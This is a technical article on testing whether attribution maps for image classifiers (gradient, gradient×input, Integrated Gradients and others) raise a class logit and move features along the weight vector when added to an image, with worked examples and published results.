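| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)ḡᵢ | Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)ḡᵢgᵢ |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding a small multiple of the gradient×input map to the image can't lower the logit, because the change is roughly proportional to the sum of the terms xᵢgᵢ², none of which is negative. The map can lower the logit only if some input values are below zero, as they are after normalisation. Gradient×input may therefore pass the test when zero represents black but fail when it represents average brightness, even with the same classifier and photograph. It also leaves every input at zero unchanged, even if changing that input would raise the logit most.

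The choice of baseline has a similar effect on Integrated Gradients. In a linear classifier ḡᵢ equals gᵢ, so a step along the map never lowers the logit with a black baseline and never raises it with a white one. This outcome also depends on a convention rather than on how well the method describes the classifier.

### Maps that fail

For the linear classifier f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the normalised input (−1, 6), the gradient is (2, 0.5) and the gradient×input map is (−2, 3). The map's values add up to the logit, 1, so it satisfies completeness exactly. Adding the map to the input once gives (−3, 9) and lowers the logit by 2.5, to −1.5. If the map's values were sensitivities, the logit would have risen by (−2)² + 3² = 13.

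The first input causes the problem. Its value is negative, so its contribution to the logit is negative, and adding that contribution to the input lowers the value further. Raising the logit would require increasing the value.

This failure extends beyond gradient×input. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that one version of it produces the same map as gradient×input if all the network's nonlinear units are ReLUs. Sixt (2024) finds that Deep Taylor Decomposition, which other researchers have cited as the theoretical basis for many attribution methods, either reduces to gradient×input or is under-constrained, meaning that its rules leave the result partly open.

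Taking absolute values causes a different failure. If the gradient of a linear classifier's logit is (2, −3), the saliency map is (2, 3), and adding it to the input changes the logit by 4 − 9 = −5. Adding the signed gradient would raise the logit by 13. The saliency map still correctly shows that the second pixel matters more. Ancona and colleagues leave absolute-value maps out of their comparison because such maps cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

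Sometimes the logit doesn't change, as with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which levels off at x = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to argue against gradient maps, which miss the input's contribution at x = 2. But it also counts against Integrated Gradients in the logit check, because at x = 2 adding the map's value of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and so does subtracting less than 1.

Integrated Gradients can also point the wrong way. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) gives the example of f(x) = e^(−x²), a bell curve with its peak at 0, using the peak as the baseline. The attribution is then f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at the peak. At both x = 1 and x = −1, the output is 0.368 and the attribution is −0.632. Adding the attribution to x = 1 moves the input towards the peak and raises the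 output to 0.873, but adding it to x = −1 moves the input away from the peak and lowers the output to 0.070. The two inputs have the same attribution but must move in opposite directions to raise the output, so no rule that chooses a direction from the attribution's sign could work for both.

### Contributions and changes to the input

Defenders of contribution maps can fairly object that the maps were never meant as changes to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as an input's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. They compare this to assigning blame, where people implicitly imagine what would have happened without the supposed cause. Both values in the failed gradient×input example are right in that sense, because setting the first input to zero raises the logit by 2 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3.

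The mathematics supports the objection. Integrated Gradients integrates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and divides the result among the pixels, so the map describes changes along that line. The logit check starts at the image and usually moves in a different direction, about which the map may contain no information.

Ancona and colleagues call methods local if they measure sensitivity and global if they measure contributions. Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10. If the person has put 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000. If the person then invests another 115, dividing it in proportion to the contributions adds about 210 to the final capital, while using the local attributions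 adds about 1,052. The contributions correctly explain the predicted capital, but they are a poor guide to investing more.

Even so, people use contribution maps to predict how changing the input will change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a standard belief in the literature that a positive attribution means the output will rise if the feature does. It also cites a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took near-zero Shapley values (another kind of contribution score) to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

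Bilodeau and colleagues prove that neither inference is valid in general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For reasonably flexible models, such as most neural networks, a user who has only a map from one of these methods can't be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output, even when the change is infinitesimal.

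An example with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. Function A stays at 0 until x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Function B rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 1 and then falls with a slope of −1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. Yet raising x above 2 increases A and decreases B, as their gradients of 1 and −1 at the input show.

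A method could lack a guarantee for every possible model and still work well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, some of tables and some of images, and found that complete and linear methods can fail there too. They recommend that users specify what they want to know about a model before querying the model directly, many times if necessary. The logit check is a small step in that direction because it runs the classifier on the changed image instead of inferring the result from the map.

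A failed logit check is therefore evidence that a contribution map is a poor guide to changing the image, but not that its contributions are wrong. Moving the image towards the baseline is a better test of the contributions, and a measure called infidelity extends this kind of comparison to other edits.

### Which maps the check suits

The check is fairest to local methods, whose values are supposed to describe small changes around the image. Bilodeau and colleagues include the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME in this group. LIME approximates the classifier near the image with a simpler model. The gradient map passes automatically, so the check is more informative for the other two. SmoothGrad, for instance, fails if the slopes at the noisy copies mostly have the opposite sign to those at the image itself.

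Fokkema and colleagues point out that the difference between a counterfactual and the original image can also serve as an attribution map. Adding the whole difference reproduces the counterfactual, so the output is guaranteed to change as intended. Adding half of it may have no effect, or even the opposite effect, if the logit doesn't rise steadily between the two images. Small steps are therefore a stricter test of such a map than the full step, but the map doesn't guarantee their effect.

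The check is poorly suited to maps that lack signs or colour channels. Grad-CAM, which calculates a coarse map from a deep layer of the network, keeps only positive values. Adding this map to a photograph would brighten a blurred patch, and the change in the logit would depend mainly on whether the classifier responds to brightness there.

Some maps give no direction for changing the image. Fokkema and colleagues use an automatic check that scores profile pictures by the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all assigned 0 to every pixel. The two averages were equal, so the slope of the squared difference was zero, even though darkening the background would have raised the score. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value and SHAP gave them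 all a tiny negative one, but making the whole picture brighter or darker doesn't change the contrast, so it wouldn't raise the score either.

Better engineering can't always prevent a map of zeros. For f(x) = x², moving left raises the output when x is negative, and moving right raises it when x is positive. A map that varies continuously with x must therefore pass through zero in between, where it gives no direction even though a large enough move either way would raise the output enough. Fokkema and colleagues prove more generally that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both vary continuously with the input and always point towards a sufficient improvement within reach. Testers should record a map of zeros as having no direction, not as a pass or a failure.

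### Controls

About half of all random directions raise the logit at small steps, so a single rise could easily be luck. The obvious control is to compare the rise with the changes caused by many samples of random noise, each with the same length as the map's edit.

In high dimensions, however, a map can easily beat random noise even if it is almost at right angles to the gradient. A random direction in N dimensions typically changes the logit by 1/√N as much as the gradient does over the same distance, which is 1/388 for 150,528 values. In the linear classifier with weights of 0.01 and −0.01, the gradient edit raised the logit by 1.5, so random noise of equal length would typically change it by 0.004. A map at an angle of 89.4 degrees to the gradient would raise it by about 0.015, about four times as much.

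Maps that the same method produced for other images are a harder control because they have similar pixel values and similar patterns of coarse and fine detail. Grabska-Barwińska compares each map with such maps in a test that alters pixels until the predicted class changes. The same comparison works for the logit check. If applying a photograph's own map raises the logit no more than applying a map from another photograph, the map may reflect the classifier's general preferences but provides little information about that photograph.

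Trying several step sizes helps to distinguish a wrong direction from overshooting. As the step shrinks, the logit change divided by the step size should approach ∇f·h. If it approaches a negative number, small steps along the map lower the logit. If it is positive for small steps and negative for large ones, the direction was right at first but the large steps went too far. The steps can't be too small, because single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits and very small logit changes are lost to rounding errors.

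Small steps also make it less likely that a bad result comes from the altered image itself. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of left it unclear whether a bad result came from the altered image, the model or the attribution method. A classifier may respond oddly to an edited photograph because it never saw anything like it in training. This is a serious problem for large edits, but with a tiny step the test measures the classifier's behaviour almost exactly at the original image.

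Pixel values have to stay between black and white, or within the corresponding limits for normalised images. Clipping keeps them in range but can change the direction of the edit enough to reverse the result. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1), the image is (1, 0.5) and the map is (1, −1). A step of 0.1 should raise the logit by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. But the first pixel is already white, so after clipping only the second pixel changes and the logit falls by 0.1. The tester should therefore calculate the prediction from the clipped edit, ∇f·(x̃ − x), where x̃ is the clipped image. Clipping can't reverse the gradient map's result at small steps, because each pixel that still changes moves in the direction that raises the logit.

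## Checking whether the change stays along the weight vector

A rise in the logit leaves open what else the edit changed in the features, and the direction check measures this.

### Splitting the feature change

The tester subtracts the original features from the new ones, which gives the feature change Δz = φ(x + εh) − φ(x), and splits it into two parts:

Δz = (w·Δz / w·w) w + r

The first part is a multiple of the weight vector w. The second, r, is the residual, which is perpendicular to w. Since w·r = 0, the logit change w·Δz comes entirely from the first part, however long r is. A map can therefore pass the logit check even if nearly all of the change it makes to the features is irrelevant to the class.

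Two edits from the coupling-layer example, where w = (1, 2), have this relationship. The ideal counterfactual moved the features by (0.1, 0.2), and the edit that combined it with an isofactual moved them by (0.3, 0.1). Both raised the logit by 0.5. For the combined edit, w·Δz / w·w is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, so the part along w is again (0.1, 0.2) and the residual is (0.2, −0.1).

Two measures describe the result, the cosine of the angle between Δz and w and the residual's share of the total length:

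cos θ = w·Δz / (‖w‖‖Δz‖)

ρ = ‖r‖ / ‖Δz‖

The ideal counterfactual has a cosine of 1 and a residual share of 0. For the combined edit, both are 0.71. Because cos²θ + ρ² = 1, the two measures carry the same information except for the cosine's sign, which shows whether the edit moved the features towards the class or away from it. The residual share is easier to read when the cosine is near 1, since even at a cosine of 0.99 the residual makes up 14% of the change's length. The cosine is easier to read when it is near 0. A random direction among 2,000 features typically has a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so 0.2 is far above chance, but the corresponding residual shares of 0.9998 and 0.98 look alike.

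The random-noise control from the logit check also works here if we record the cosine instead of the logit change. It is a better comparison than a random direction in feature space, because a classifier turns some pixel patterns into much larger feature changes than others.

Small steps are important here too, because a straight line in pixel space usually becomes a curve in feature space, so an edit that starts exactly along w drifts away from it. In the coupling-layer example, the pixel direction (1, 0.48) starts exactly along w. The feature change is 2 degrees off w after a step of 0.1 times that direction, and 8.5 degrees off after a step of 0.5 times it.

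### Why the gradient map leaves the weight vector

For small steps, the feature change depends on the Jacobian of φ. This matrix, J, has one row for each feature and one column for each pixel, and each entry is the slope of that feature with respect to that pixel. A small edit εh moves the features by about εJh. (This J runs from pixels to features, the opposite direction to the matrix in the diffeomorphic method described earlier.)

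The logit is w·φ(x) + b, so by the chain rule the gradient map is

∇f = Jᵀw

Adding a small multiple of this map to the image therefore moves the features in the direction

J(Jᵀw) = JJᵀw

The ideal change must move the features along w itself. The pixel change v that does this satisfies Jv = w, so v = J⁻¹w if φ is invertible. The two feature changes point the same way only if JJᵀw is a multiple of w, that is, if w is an eigenvector of JJᵀ. Ordinary training does not ensure this. J also varies from image to image in a non-linear network, so the condition could hold for one image but not another.

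Suppose φ multiplies the first pixel by 2 and the second by 0.5, so J = diag(2, 0.5), and w = (1, 1).

| | Gradient step | Ideal step |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel change | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| Feature change | (4, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| Logit change | 4.25 | 2 |
| Cosine with w | 0.75 | 1 |
| Length of residual | 2.65 | 0 |

The two pixel changes have the same length, 2.06, but the gradient step raises the logit more than twice as much. For a linear classifier like this one, no step of the same length can raise the logit more, because the gradient is the direction in which the logit rises fastest for a given distance in pixels. The ideal step differs because it minimizes the distance moved in features, rather than pixels, for a given rise in the logit.

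Splitting the gradient step into two parts shows what the residual does to the image. The part that moves the features along w is (1.06, 4.25), which is 2.125 times the ideal step. The part that produces the residual is (0.94, −3.75). This second part has no effect on the logit, but it darkens pixel 2 enough to cancel most of the brightening from the first part, so the full step mainly changes pixel 1.

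How closely the gradient moves the features along w depends on both w and J. With w = (1, 0), it moves them exactly along w. With w = (1, 4), it moves them by (4, 1), and the cosine between this change and w drops to 0.47. The cosine can never be negative, because its numerator, w·JJᵀw, is the squared length of the gradient map.

In the coupling-layer classifier, the gradient map moves the features in nearly the same direction as w. At the image (0.5, 0.4), they move in the direction (3.8, 8.445), only 2.3 degrees from w. The angle is 0 degrees at (0, 0.5) and 13 degrees at (0.9, 0.9). Whether the cosine is low therefore has to be measured for each classifier and image, since the algebra only shows that there is no reason to expect a cosine of 1.

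Other maps are no more guaranteed to move the features along w, since each moves them by εJh for its own h, but they can do so by chance. Gradient×input multiplies the gradient (2, 0.5) by the pixel values, so the image (0.0625, 1) gives the map (0.125, 0.5). This map moves the features by (0.25, 0.25), exactly along w. If the two pixel values are swapped, the same method moves the features almost entirely along the first feature. A perfect score on one image is therefore weak evidence for the method, and the tester needs scores from many images.

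### Noise and realistic changes

In a network trained on photographs, the gradient tends to favour noise because the network stretches space very unevenly. Dombrowski and colleagues measured this unevenness at 100 random images from each of their datasets. In their trained invertible networks, a few directions in the code had large effects on the image and a great many had tiny ones. This fits the idea that photographs occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible images.

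The reverse holds from images to codes. For the same amount of pixel change, a realistic change such as a wider smile moves the code a little, while meaningless static moves it a lot, because the network has to stretch the directions in which images vary little until they fill a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose static moves its feature 100 times as far as a realistic change of the same size moves its own, and w weights the two features equally. The gradient map, Jᵀw, then contains 100 times as much static as realistic change, and the ratio is reversed in the ideal change, J⁻¹w.

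Dombrowski and colleagues report distances consistent with this. They edited images until a classifier reached 99% confidence in a target class, following the gradient in either pixel space or code space. They then measured how far each edit had moved the image and its code.

| Images | Pixel gradient: image distance | Pixel gradient: code distance | Code gradient: image distance | Code gradient: code distance |
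|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.54 | 41.86 | 4.82 | 35.26 |
| Portraits | 2.84 | 473.72 | 19.10 | 138.35 |
| Chest X-rays | 1.59 | 355.50 | 13.69 | 64.90 |

On portraits, following the pixel gradient changed the image far less than the other method did but moved its code more than three times as far. For each unit of pixel change, the code moved 167 units with the pixel gradient and 7 with the other method. The gap is much smaller for digits, but even there the codes of the noisy edits were about as far from their own originals (41.86) as from other images of the original class (42.12 on average).

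If the classifier's logit were linear in the code, the gradient in code space would be w, and following it would produce the ideal counterfactual. But the classifier in these experiments was a separate network with no weight vector on the codes, so the distances cannot be turned into cosines. The distances do show that the pixel gradient caused much more movement than was needed to bring the classifier to 99%.

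The abstract of *Interpretability Through Invertibility* reports that gradient-based methods produce meaningless adversarial perturbations. The JJᵀw argument and the uneven stretching would together explain this. But the abstract gives no numbers, and the argument is only a deduction from the chain rule, so the angles still need to be measured.

### What a meaningful change scores

A meaningful change to an image can have a cosine below 0.2, so a cosine of 0.2 doesn't by itself make a map bad. In their study of block-shaped animals, Sixt and colleagues altered one attribute at a time and measured the feature change and its mean angle to w. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first two.

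| Attribute altered | Length of feature change | Angle to w | Cosine | Length along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 70.8 | 79.9° | 0.18 | 12.4 |
| Colour | 53.8 | 85.3° | 0.08 | 4.4 |
| Shape | 66.9 | 88.5° | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| Background | 60.3 | 89.7° | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Even changing the legs' position, which affects this classifier most, produces a residual about 98% as long as the whole feature change. An invertible network must preserve all the information in the image, so moving the legs also changes features that encode each block's position, whether or not the class depends on those features.

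The angles rank the attributes in the same order as their effects on the logit, but the lengths do not, since altering the background moved the features further than altering the colour did. A tester should therefore compare a map's cosine with those of known, meaningful image edits, measured on the same classifier. On this classifier, a map with a cosine of 0.2 would be better aligned with w than a change to the legs is.

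A low cosine alone also can't distinguish an adversarial edit from a meaningful one that also changes irrelevant features. With an invertible classifier, the tester can see the residual's effect by running the network backwards from z + r, which produces an image with the same logit as the original. If the animal appears in a different place, the map has mixed relevant and irrelevant changes that a person could recognise. If the image looks like the original covered in static, the map mostly captures noise.

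This inspection isn't possible with an ordinary classifier, where even a perfect cosine may mean little. Many pixel changes produce the same feature change, so one can solve for the smallest pixel change that moves the features exactly along w, unless some combination of features cannot move at all. That pixel change has a cosine of 1 by construction, but it could still look like static.

Ordinary classifiers can also limit how high the cosine can get. If the features come straight from ReLUs, any feature whose ReLU input is well below zero stays at zero under a small edit. Suppose half of the features are inactive in this way and w has weights of equal size on all the features. A small edit can't change the inactive half, so the highest possible cosine is √0.5, or about 0.71. The tester can calculate this limit by dividing the length of w restricted to the active features by the full length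 of w.

### Rescaling the features

The direction check depends on how the classifier scales its features. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the logit for every image unchanged. But if that unit is a feature, its value becomes ten times as large and its entry in w a tenth as large, so w points in a different direction.

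More generally, we can replace the features z with z′ = Az, where A is an invertible matrix. The weight vector w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w then gives the same logits, because w′·z′ = w·z. The gradient map also stays the same, since it depends only on how the logit changes with the pixels.

In the example with J = diag(2, 0.5), halving the first feature and doubling the second makes the features equal the pixels and changes the weight vector from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). The gradient map (2, 0.5) then moves the features exactly along the weight vector, so its cosine rises from 0.75 to 1. The cosine of the previously ideal step, (0.5, 2), falls to 0.47. The ranking of the two steps reverses even though the map and the classifier's behaviour stay the same.

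This is a serious weakness in the check. A map that fails under one description of the classifier's features could pass under another that is equally accurate. If φ is linear, some rescaling always makes the gradient map pass on every image. If φ is non-linear, we can still choose an image and find a rescaling that makes the map pass on it.

A further ambiguity with several classes is that the probabilities don't determine the direction of each weight vector. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes those directions, but it also changes all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. If the tester uses the difference between two classes' weight vectors and computes the map for the difference between their logits, the added vector cancels out.

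A standard normal prior on the features limits how they can be rescaled. It gives every feature a variance of 1 and makes all features uncorrelated. Multiplying a feature by 10 would raise its variance to 100, so the feature would no longer match the prior. The only linear changes that preserve the distribution are rotations and reflections, which change z and w in the same way and leave every cosine unchanged.

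Some non-linear freedom remains in the choice of features. Suppose there are three features, the logit equals the first, and we rotate the other two around the first axis by an angle in radians equal to the first feature. The distribution is still standard normal and the logit is still the first feature, but a straight line along w in the new features is a spiral in the old ones. Starting from (0, 1, 0), a move of 0.5 along w in the new features corresponds to a change of (0.5, −0.12, −0.48) in the old ones, with a cosine of 0.71 to w. Both versions fit the prior equally well, so two networks could give the same logits and yet have different ideal counterfactuals.

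In Sixt and colleagues' network, the prior applies only after the layers that follow z. Those layers can undo a rescaling of z, so the prior does little to constrain the scale of the classifier's own features.

A tester can remove the dependence on linear rescaling by measuring the features' covariance matrix, Σ, over a large set of images. It records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The adjusted cosine is

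cos θ = w·Δz / (√(w·Σw) √(Δz·Σ⁻¹Δz))

Any rescaling by A changes w, Δz and Σ, but these changes cancel in this formula. If the features are standard normal, Σ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, the adjusted cosine is highest when the feature change points along Σw instead of w. The adjusted cosine also depends on which images the tester used to measure Σ, and there must be more images than features for Σ to have an inverse.

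### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists, who often train linear classifiers on brain recordings, use the vector Σw to find which signals relate to a task. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* follows the distinction that Haufe and colleagues made in 2014 between backward and forward models. A classifier's weights form a backward model, which recovers the label from the data. A forward model describes how the data vary with the quantity that the classifier recovers. For a linear classifier, the forward pattern is a = Σw.

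The weights and the pattern can differ greatly. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example with two brain connections. The first equals the behaviour to be predicted minus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. Adding them predicts the behaviour perfectly, so both receive a weight of 1, but the second is unrelated to the behaviour and its pattern value is close to zero. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the same effect in magnetic recordings of brain activity, where a decoder may give weight to a source with no relevant signal to cancel noise which that source shares with others.

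An image classifier could do something similar. Suppose one feature measures how bright an animal's coat looks in the photograph, which is the coat's own brightness plus the lighting, and another measures the lighting alone. A classifier can then recover the coat's own brightness by subtracting the second feature from the first, with w = (1, −1). Adding w to the features raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. In the corresponding image, the coat's own brightness is 2 units higher and the lighting is 1 unit dimmer. An edit that brightens only the coat moves the features by (1, 0), which has a cosine of just 0.71 with w.

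If coat and lighting vary independently and equally across the photographs, the pattern Σw is (1, 0), so the adjusted cosine gives the edit to the coat a perfect score. By this standard, the so-called ideal counterfactual contains an unnecessary change to the lighting. A viewer might conclude from it that darker scenes raise the classifier's score, although lighting alone carries no information about the class.

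Patterns can mislead in the opposite way, by including features that the classifier ignores. Suppose the logit depends only on the first of two features, so that w = (1, 0). If both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the pattern is (1, 0.8), so an edit along it changes the second feature too. The weights are the right choice for questions about the classifier, such as whether the second feature affects its output. The pattern is better for finding what usually differs between images with high and low logits.

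The tester can report the edit's cosine with both w and the pattern. The covariance of each feature with the logit, calculated over a set of images, gives the pattern without the full matrix Σ. With 2,000 features, this takes 2,000 covariances instead of about two million. If a map's edit has a high cosine with the pattern and a low one with w, the edit probably resembles a natural change in the data, and the classifier's weights partly serve to cancel correlated features.

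### The map or the model

Suppose that adding a gradient map to a portrait raises the "smiling" logit, but covers the face with faint static and moves the features mostly at right angles to the weight vector w. It would be odd to call the map unfaithful for this, because its values are still the true slopes and the static does raise the logit. Elliott recounts two explanations of adversarial perturbations, the large number of pixels and exploding gradients, and both are properties of the classifier rather than the map.

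This defence of the map is less complete for an invertible classifier, because the same network at the same image also provides J⁻¹w. If the network is well trained, this produces a visible, realistic change. The classifier therefore responds both to changes that look like static and to changes in a smile. The gradient map shows where the classifier is most sensitive per unit of pixel change, and people are wrong to read it as an explanation of how the classifier tells real portraits apart.

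One way to separate the two causes is to keep the attribution method and change the classifier. Adversarial training changes the classifier by adding correctly labelled adversarial images to its training set, so that it learns to resist them. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that the gradients of such classifiers correlate with the image and highlight features that people can recognise.

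A linear classifier without a constant term shows why there might be a connection. If g is its gradient, the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is |g·x|/‖g‖, which equals ‖x‖ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between g and x. An image of a given length can therefore be far from the boundary only if the gradient is well aligned with the image, positively or negatively. Singh and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result for ReLU networks.

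They also compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers directly. They made small changes to images to disturb their Integrated Gradients maps and measured how many of the top-ranked pixels stayed top-ranked. They separately measured accuracy on adversarial images.

| Images | Overlap of maps, ordinary training | Overlap of maps, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, adversarial |
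|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 40.25% | 69.00% | 0% | 44.07% |
| Flowers | 38.22% | 80.84% | 0% | 69.85% |
| Traffic signs | 68.74% | 86.13% | 19.9% | 87.49% |
| House numbers | 60.43% | 39.67% | 0% | 50.12% |

The method was the same throughout, so the differences come from the classifiers. Adversarial training made the maps much more stable on three of the four datasets. On the house-number dataset it made them less stable, even though accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 50%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.26% to 87.32%.

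Part of the instability of maps on ordinary classifiers is unavoidable. Singh and colleagues show that if a map's values add up to the logit, the logit can't change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in those values. In the earlier linear example, invisible noise raises the logit by 5.9, so the absolute changes in any such map must total at least 5.9. No attribution method with this property could give nearly identical maps for the images with and without the noise.

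Their own training method directly rewards the network for a gradient that resembles the image. It pushes the cosine between the image and the gradient of the correct class's logit above the cosine for the highest-scoring wrong class. On CIFAR-10, this raised the overlap of the maps to 92.90%, well above adversarial training, but accuracy under attack was lower, at 37.58%. On flowers, the overlap was about the same as with adversarial training, but accuracy under attack was less than half as high, at 33.08%. So a classifier can have stable, image-like maps and still be fairly easy to fool.

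The gradient map is as faithful to the ordinary classifier as to the robust one, even though the robust classifier's gradients are clearer. Adversarial training moves the sensitivity that the map describes closer to what people expect, which makes the map more plausible.

These experiments did not measure feature changes against w, and the algebra does not guarantee that a more robust classifier would do better on the direction check. Suppose again that J = diag(2, 0.5), and that one classifier has w = (1, 1) while a second has a weight vector of the same length in the direction (1, 4). The second relies less on the feature that responds strongly to pixels. A pixel change of length 1 can move its logit by at most 0.97, compared with 2.06 for the first, so it is less than half as sensitive to small perturbations. But the cosine for its gradient map is lower, at 0.47 instead of 0.75. The cosine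 rises back towards 1 only when w gives almost no weight to the sensitive feature.

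## What happened when maps were added to images on ordinary classifiers

Two groups of researchers have added attribution maps to images and recorded how ordinary classifiers responded. Both measured the output but not the features, so their results are relevant to the logit check, but neither group tried the direction check.

### Scoring the change

Tjoa, Khok and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI*, call their procedure augmentative explanation. They add a map h to an image x and ask whether the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class. They wanted to answer the complaint that heatmaps reveal nothing except where a network is looking. Their measure, the confidence optimisation score, compares the classifier's outputs before and after the edit:

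s = κ · [f(x + h) − f(x)]

f(x) is the list of logits for all C classes, and κ holds fixed weights, 1 for the true class and −1/(C − 1) for each of the others. The score is therefore the change in the true class's logit minus the average change in the other logits, so an edit that raises every logit equally scores zero. With two classes, the score is the change in the difference between the two logits.

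Tjoa and colleagues take a positive score to mean that the correct class has become more probable, which is true with two classes but not always with more. Suppose the logits are (5, 5, 0), the first class is the true one, and an edit changes the logits by 1, 3 and −3. The changes in the other two classes average to zero, so the score is 1, but the probability of the true class falls from 50% to 12%. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single other class can overtake the true class while barely lowering the score.

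They tested six methods on two standard image networks, ResNet34 and AlexNet, using ImageNet and chest X-rays from healthy people and pneumonia patients. The methods were Saliency (the absolute gradient), gradient×input, Grad-CAM, Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT. Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation alter the gradient as it passes back through the network. According to *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), Deconvolution sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU, whether or not the unit was active for the image, and Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal at inactive units. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. By these definitions, none of the six is the plain signed gradient, the only map certain to raise its own logit at small steps.

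Even the signed gradient of a single logit could get a negative score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to all logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without affecting the loss. Suppose a classifier's two logits are 3x₁ − 2x₂ and 0. Adding the first logit's gradient, (3, −2), to the image raises the difference between the first logit and the second by 13. Now add 10x₂ to both logits. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the first logit's gradient becomes (3, 8), and adding that to the image lowers the difference by 7. A map intended to raise the score should therefore be computed from the same weighted combination of logits as the score.

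### Dividing each map by its largest value

Tjoa and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value before adding it to the image. This keeps the map's direction the same but makes the size of the edit depend on a single value in the map.

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose a linear classifier has a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 for each of them. Dividing its gradient map by the map's largest absolute value turns every entry into 1 or −1, and adding the result to the image raises the logit by 1,966. If one of the slopes were 1 instead, the division would leave the map unchanged, and adding it would raise the logit by only 20.7. Dividing each map by its length gives similar rises of 4.4 and 4.5.

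After each map is divided by its maximum, dense maps with many values near that maximum produce much larger edits than maps with a few sharp peaks. A difference in score between two methods may therefore reflect only the size of the edits. The division also hides differences between images, because a map whose values are all close to zero because the output has levelled off ends up with the same maximum as any other map.

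The edits were also large by the standards of the logit check. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 1 takes a pixel from black to white. Tjoa and colleagues normalised the ImageNet photographs with a standard deviation of about 0.225 per channel, so a change of 1 in the normalised values is about 57 brightness levels out of 255. The slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the effect of such an edit.

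It is also unclear whether processing maps helps in other tests. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) compared 23 methods with a protocol meant to improve on deleting pixels step by step, and found that raw attribution values did better than earlier work had suggested.

### Results on photographs and X-rays

On ImageNet, adding the maps generally did not produce positive scores, and the highest scores were around 10. On the X-rays, Deconvolution reached scores above 80. A logit difference of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%, so a change of 80 is far more than a near-certain prediction requires. This suggests that the edit pushed the network well outside its usual range, where its behavior is poor evidence of how it treats the original image.

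Tjoa and colleagues also measured accuracy after adding the maps to the images. The last column of the table is for a small network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19, lung opacity and viral pneumonia.

| Map added | ImageNet, ResNet34 | ImageNet, AlexNet | Pneumonia, ResNet34 | Pneumonia, AlexNet | COVID-19, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 62.8% | 86.5% |
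| Saliency | 71.5% | 53.0% | 69.1% | 62.8% | 82.1% |
| Gradient×input | 52.6% | 34.7% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.3% | 54.2% | 67.1% | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| Deconvolution | 65.9% | 36.4% | 69.1% | 63.6% | 24.5% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.6% | 48.4% | 68.9% | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepLIFT | 61.0% | 40.7% | 61.9% | 54.6% | 56.2% |

Tjoa and colleagues computed each map for the class that the classifier had predicted, which was not always the true class. If adding a map strengthened the prediction it was computed for, the classifier would become more confident in its right and wrong answers alike, and accuracy would not change. Gradient×input lowered ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet from 72.2% to 52.6%, so the classifier must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 19.6% of the images, even though the map added to each of those images was computed for the right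 answer.

Negative pixel values in normalised photographs may explain part of this, since they can reverse the effect of gradient×input. The size of the edit probably contributed too.

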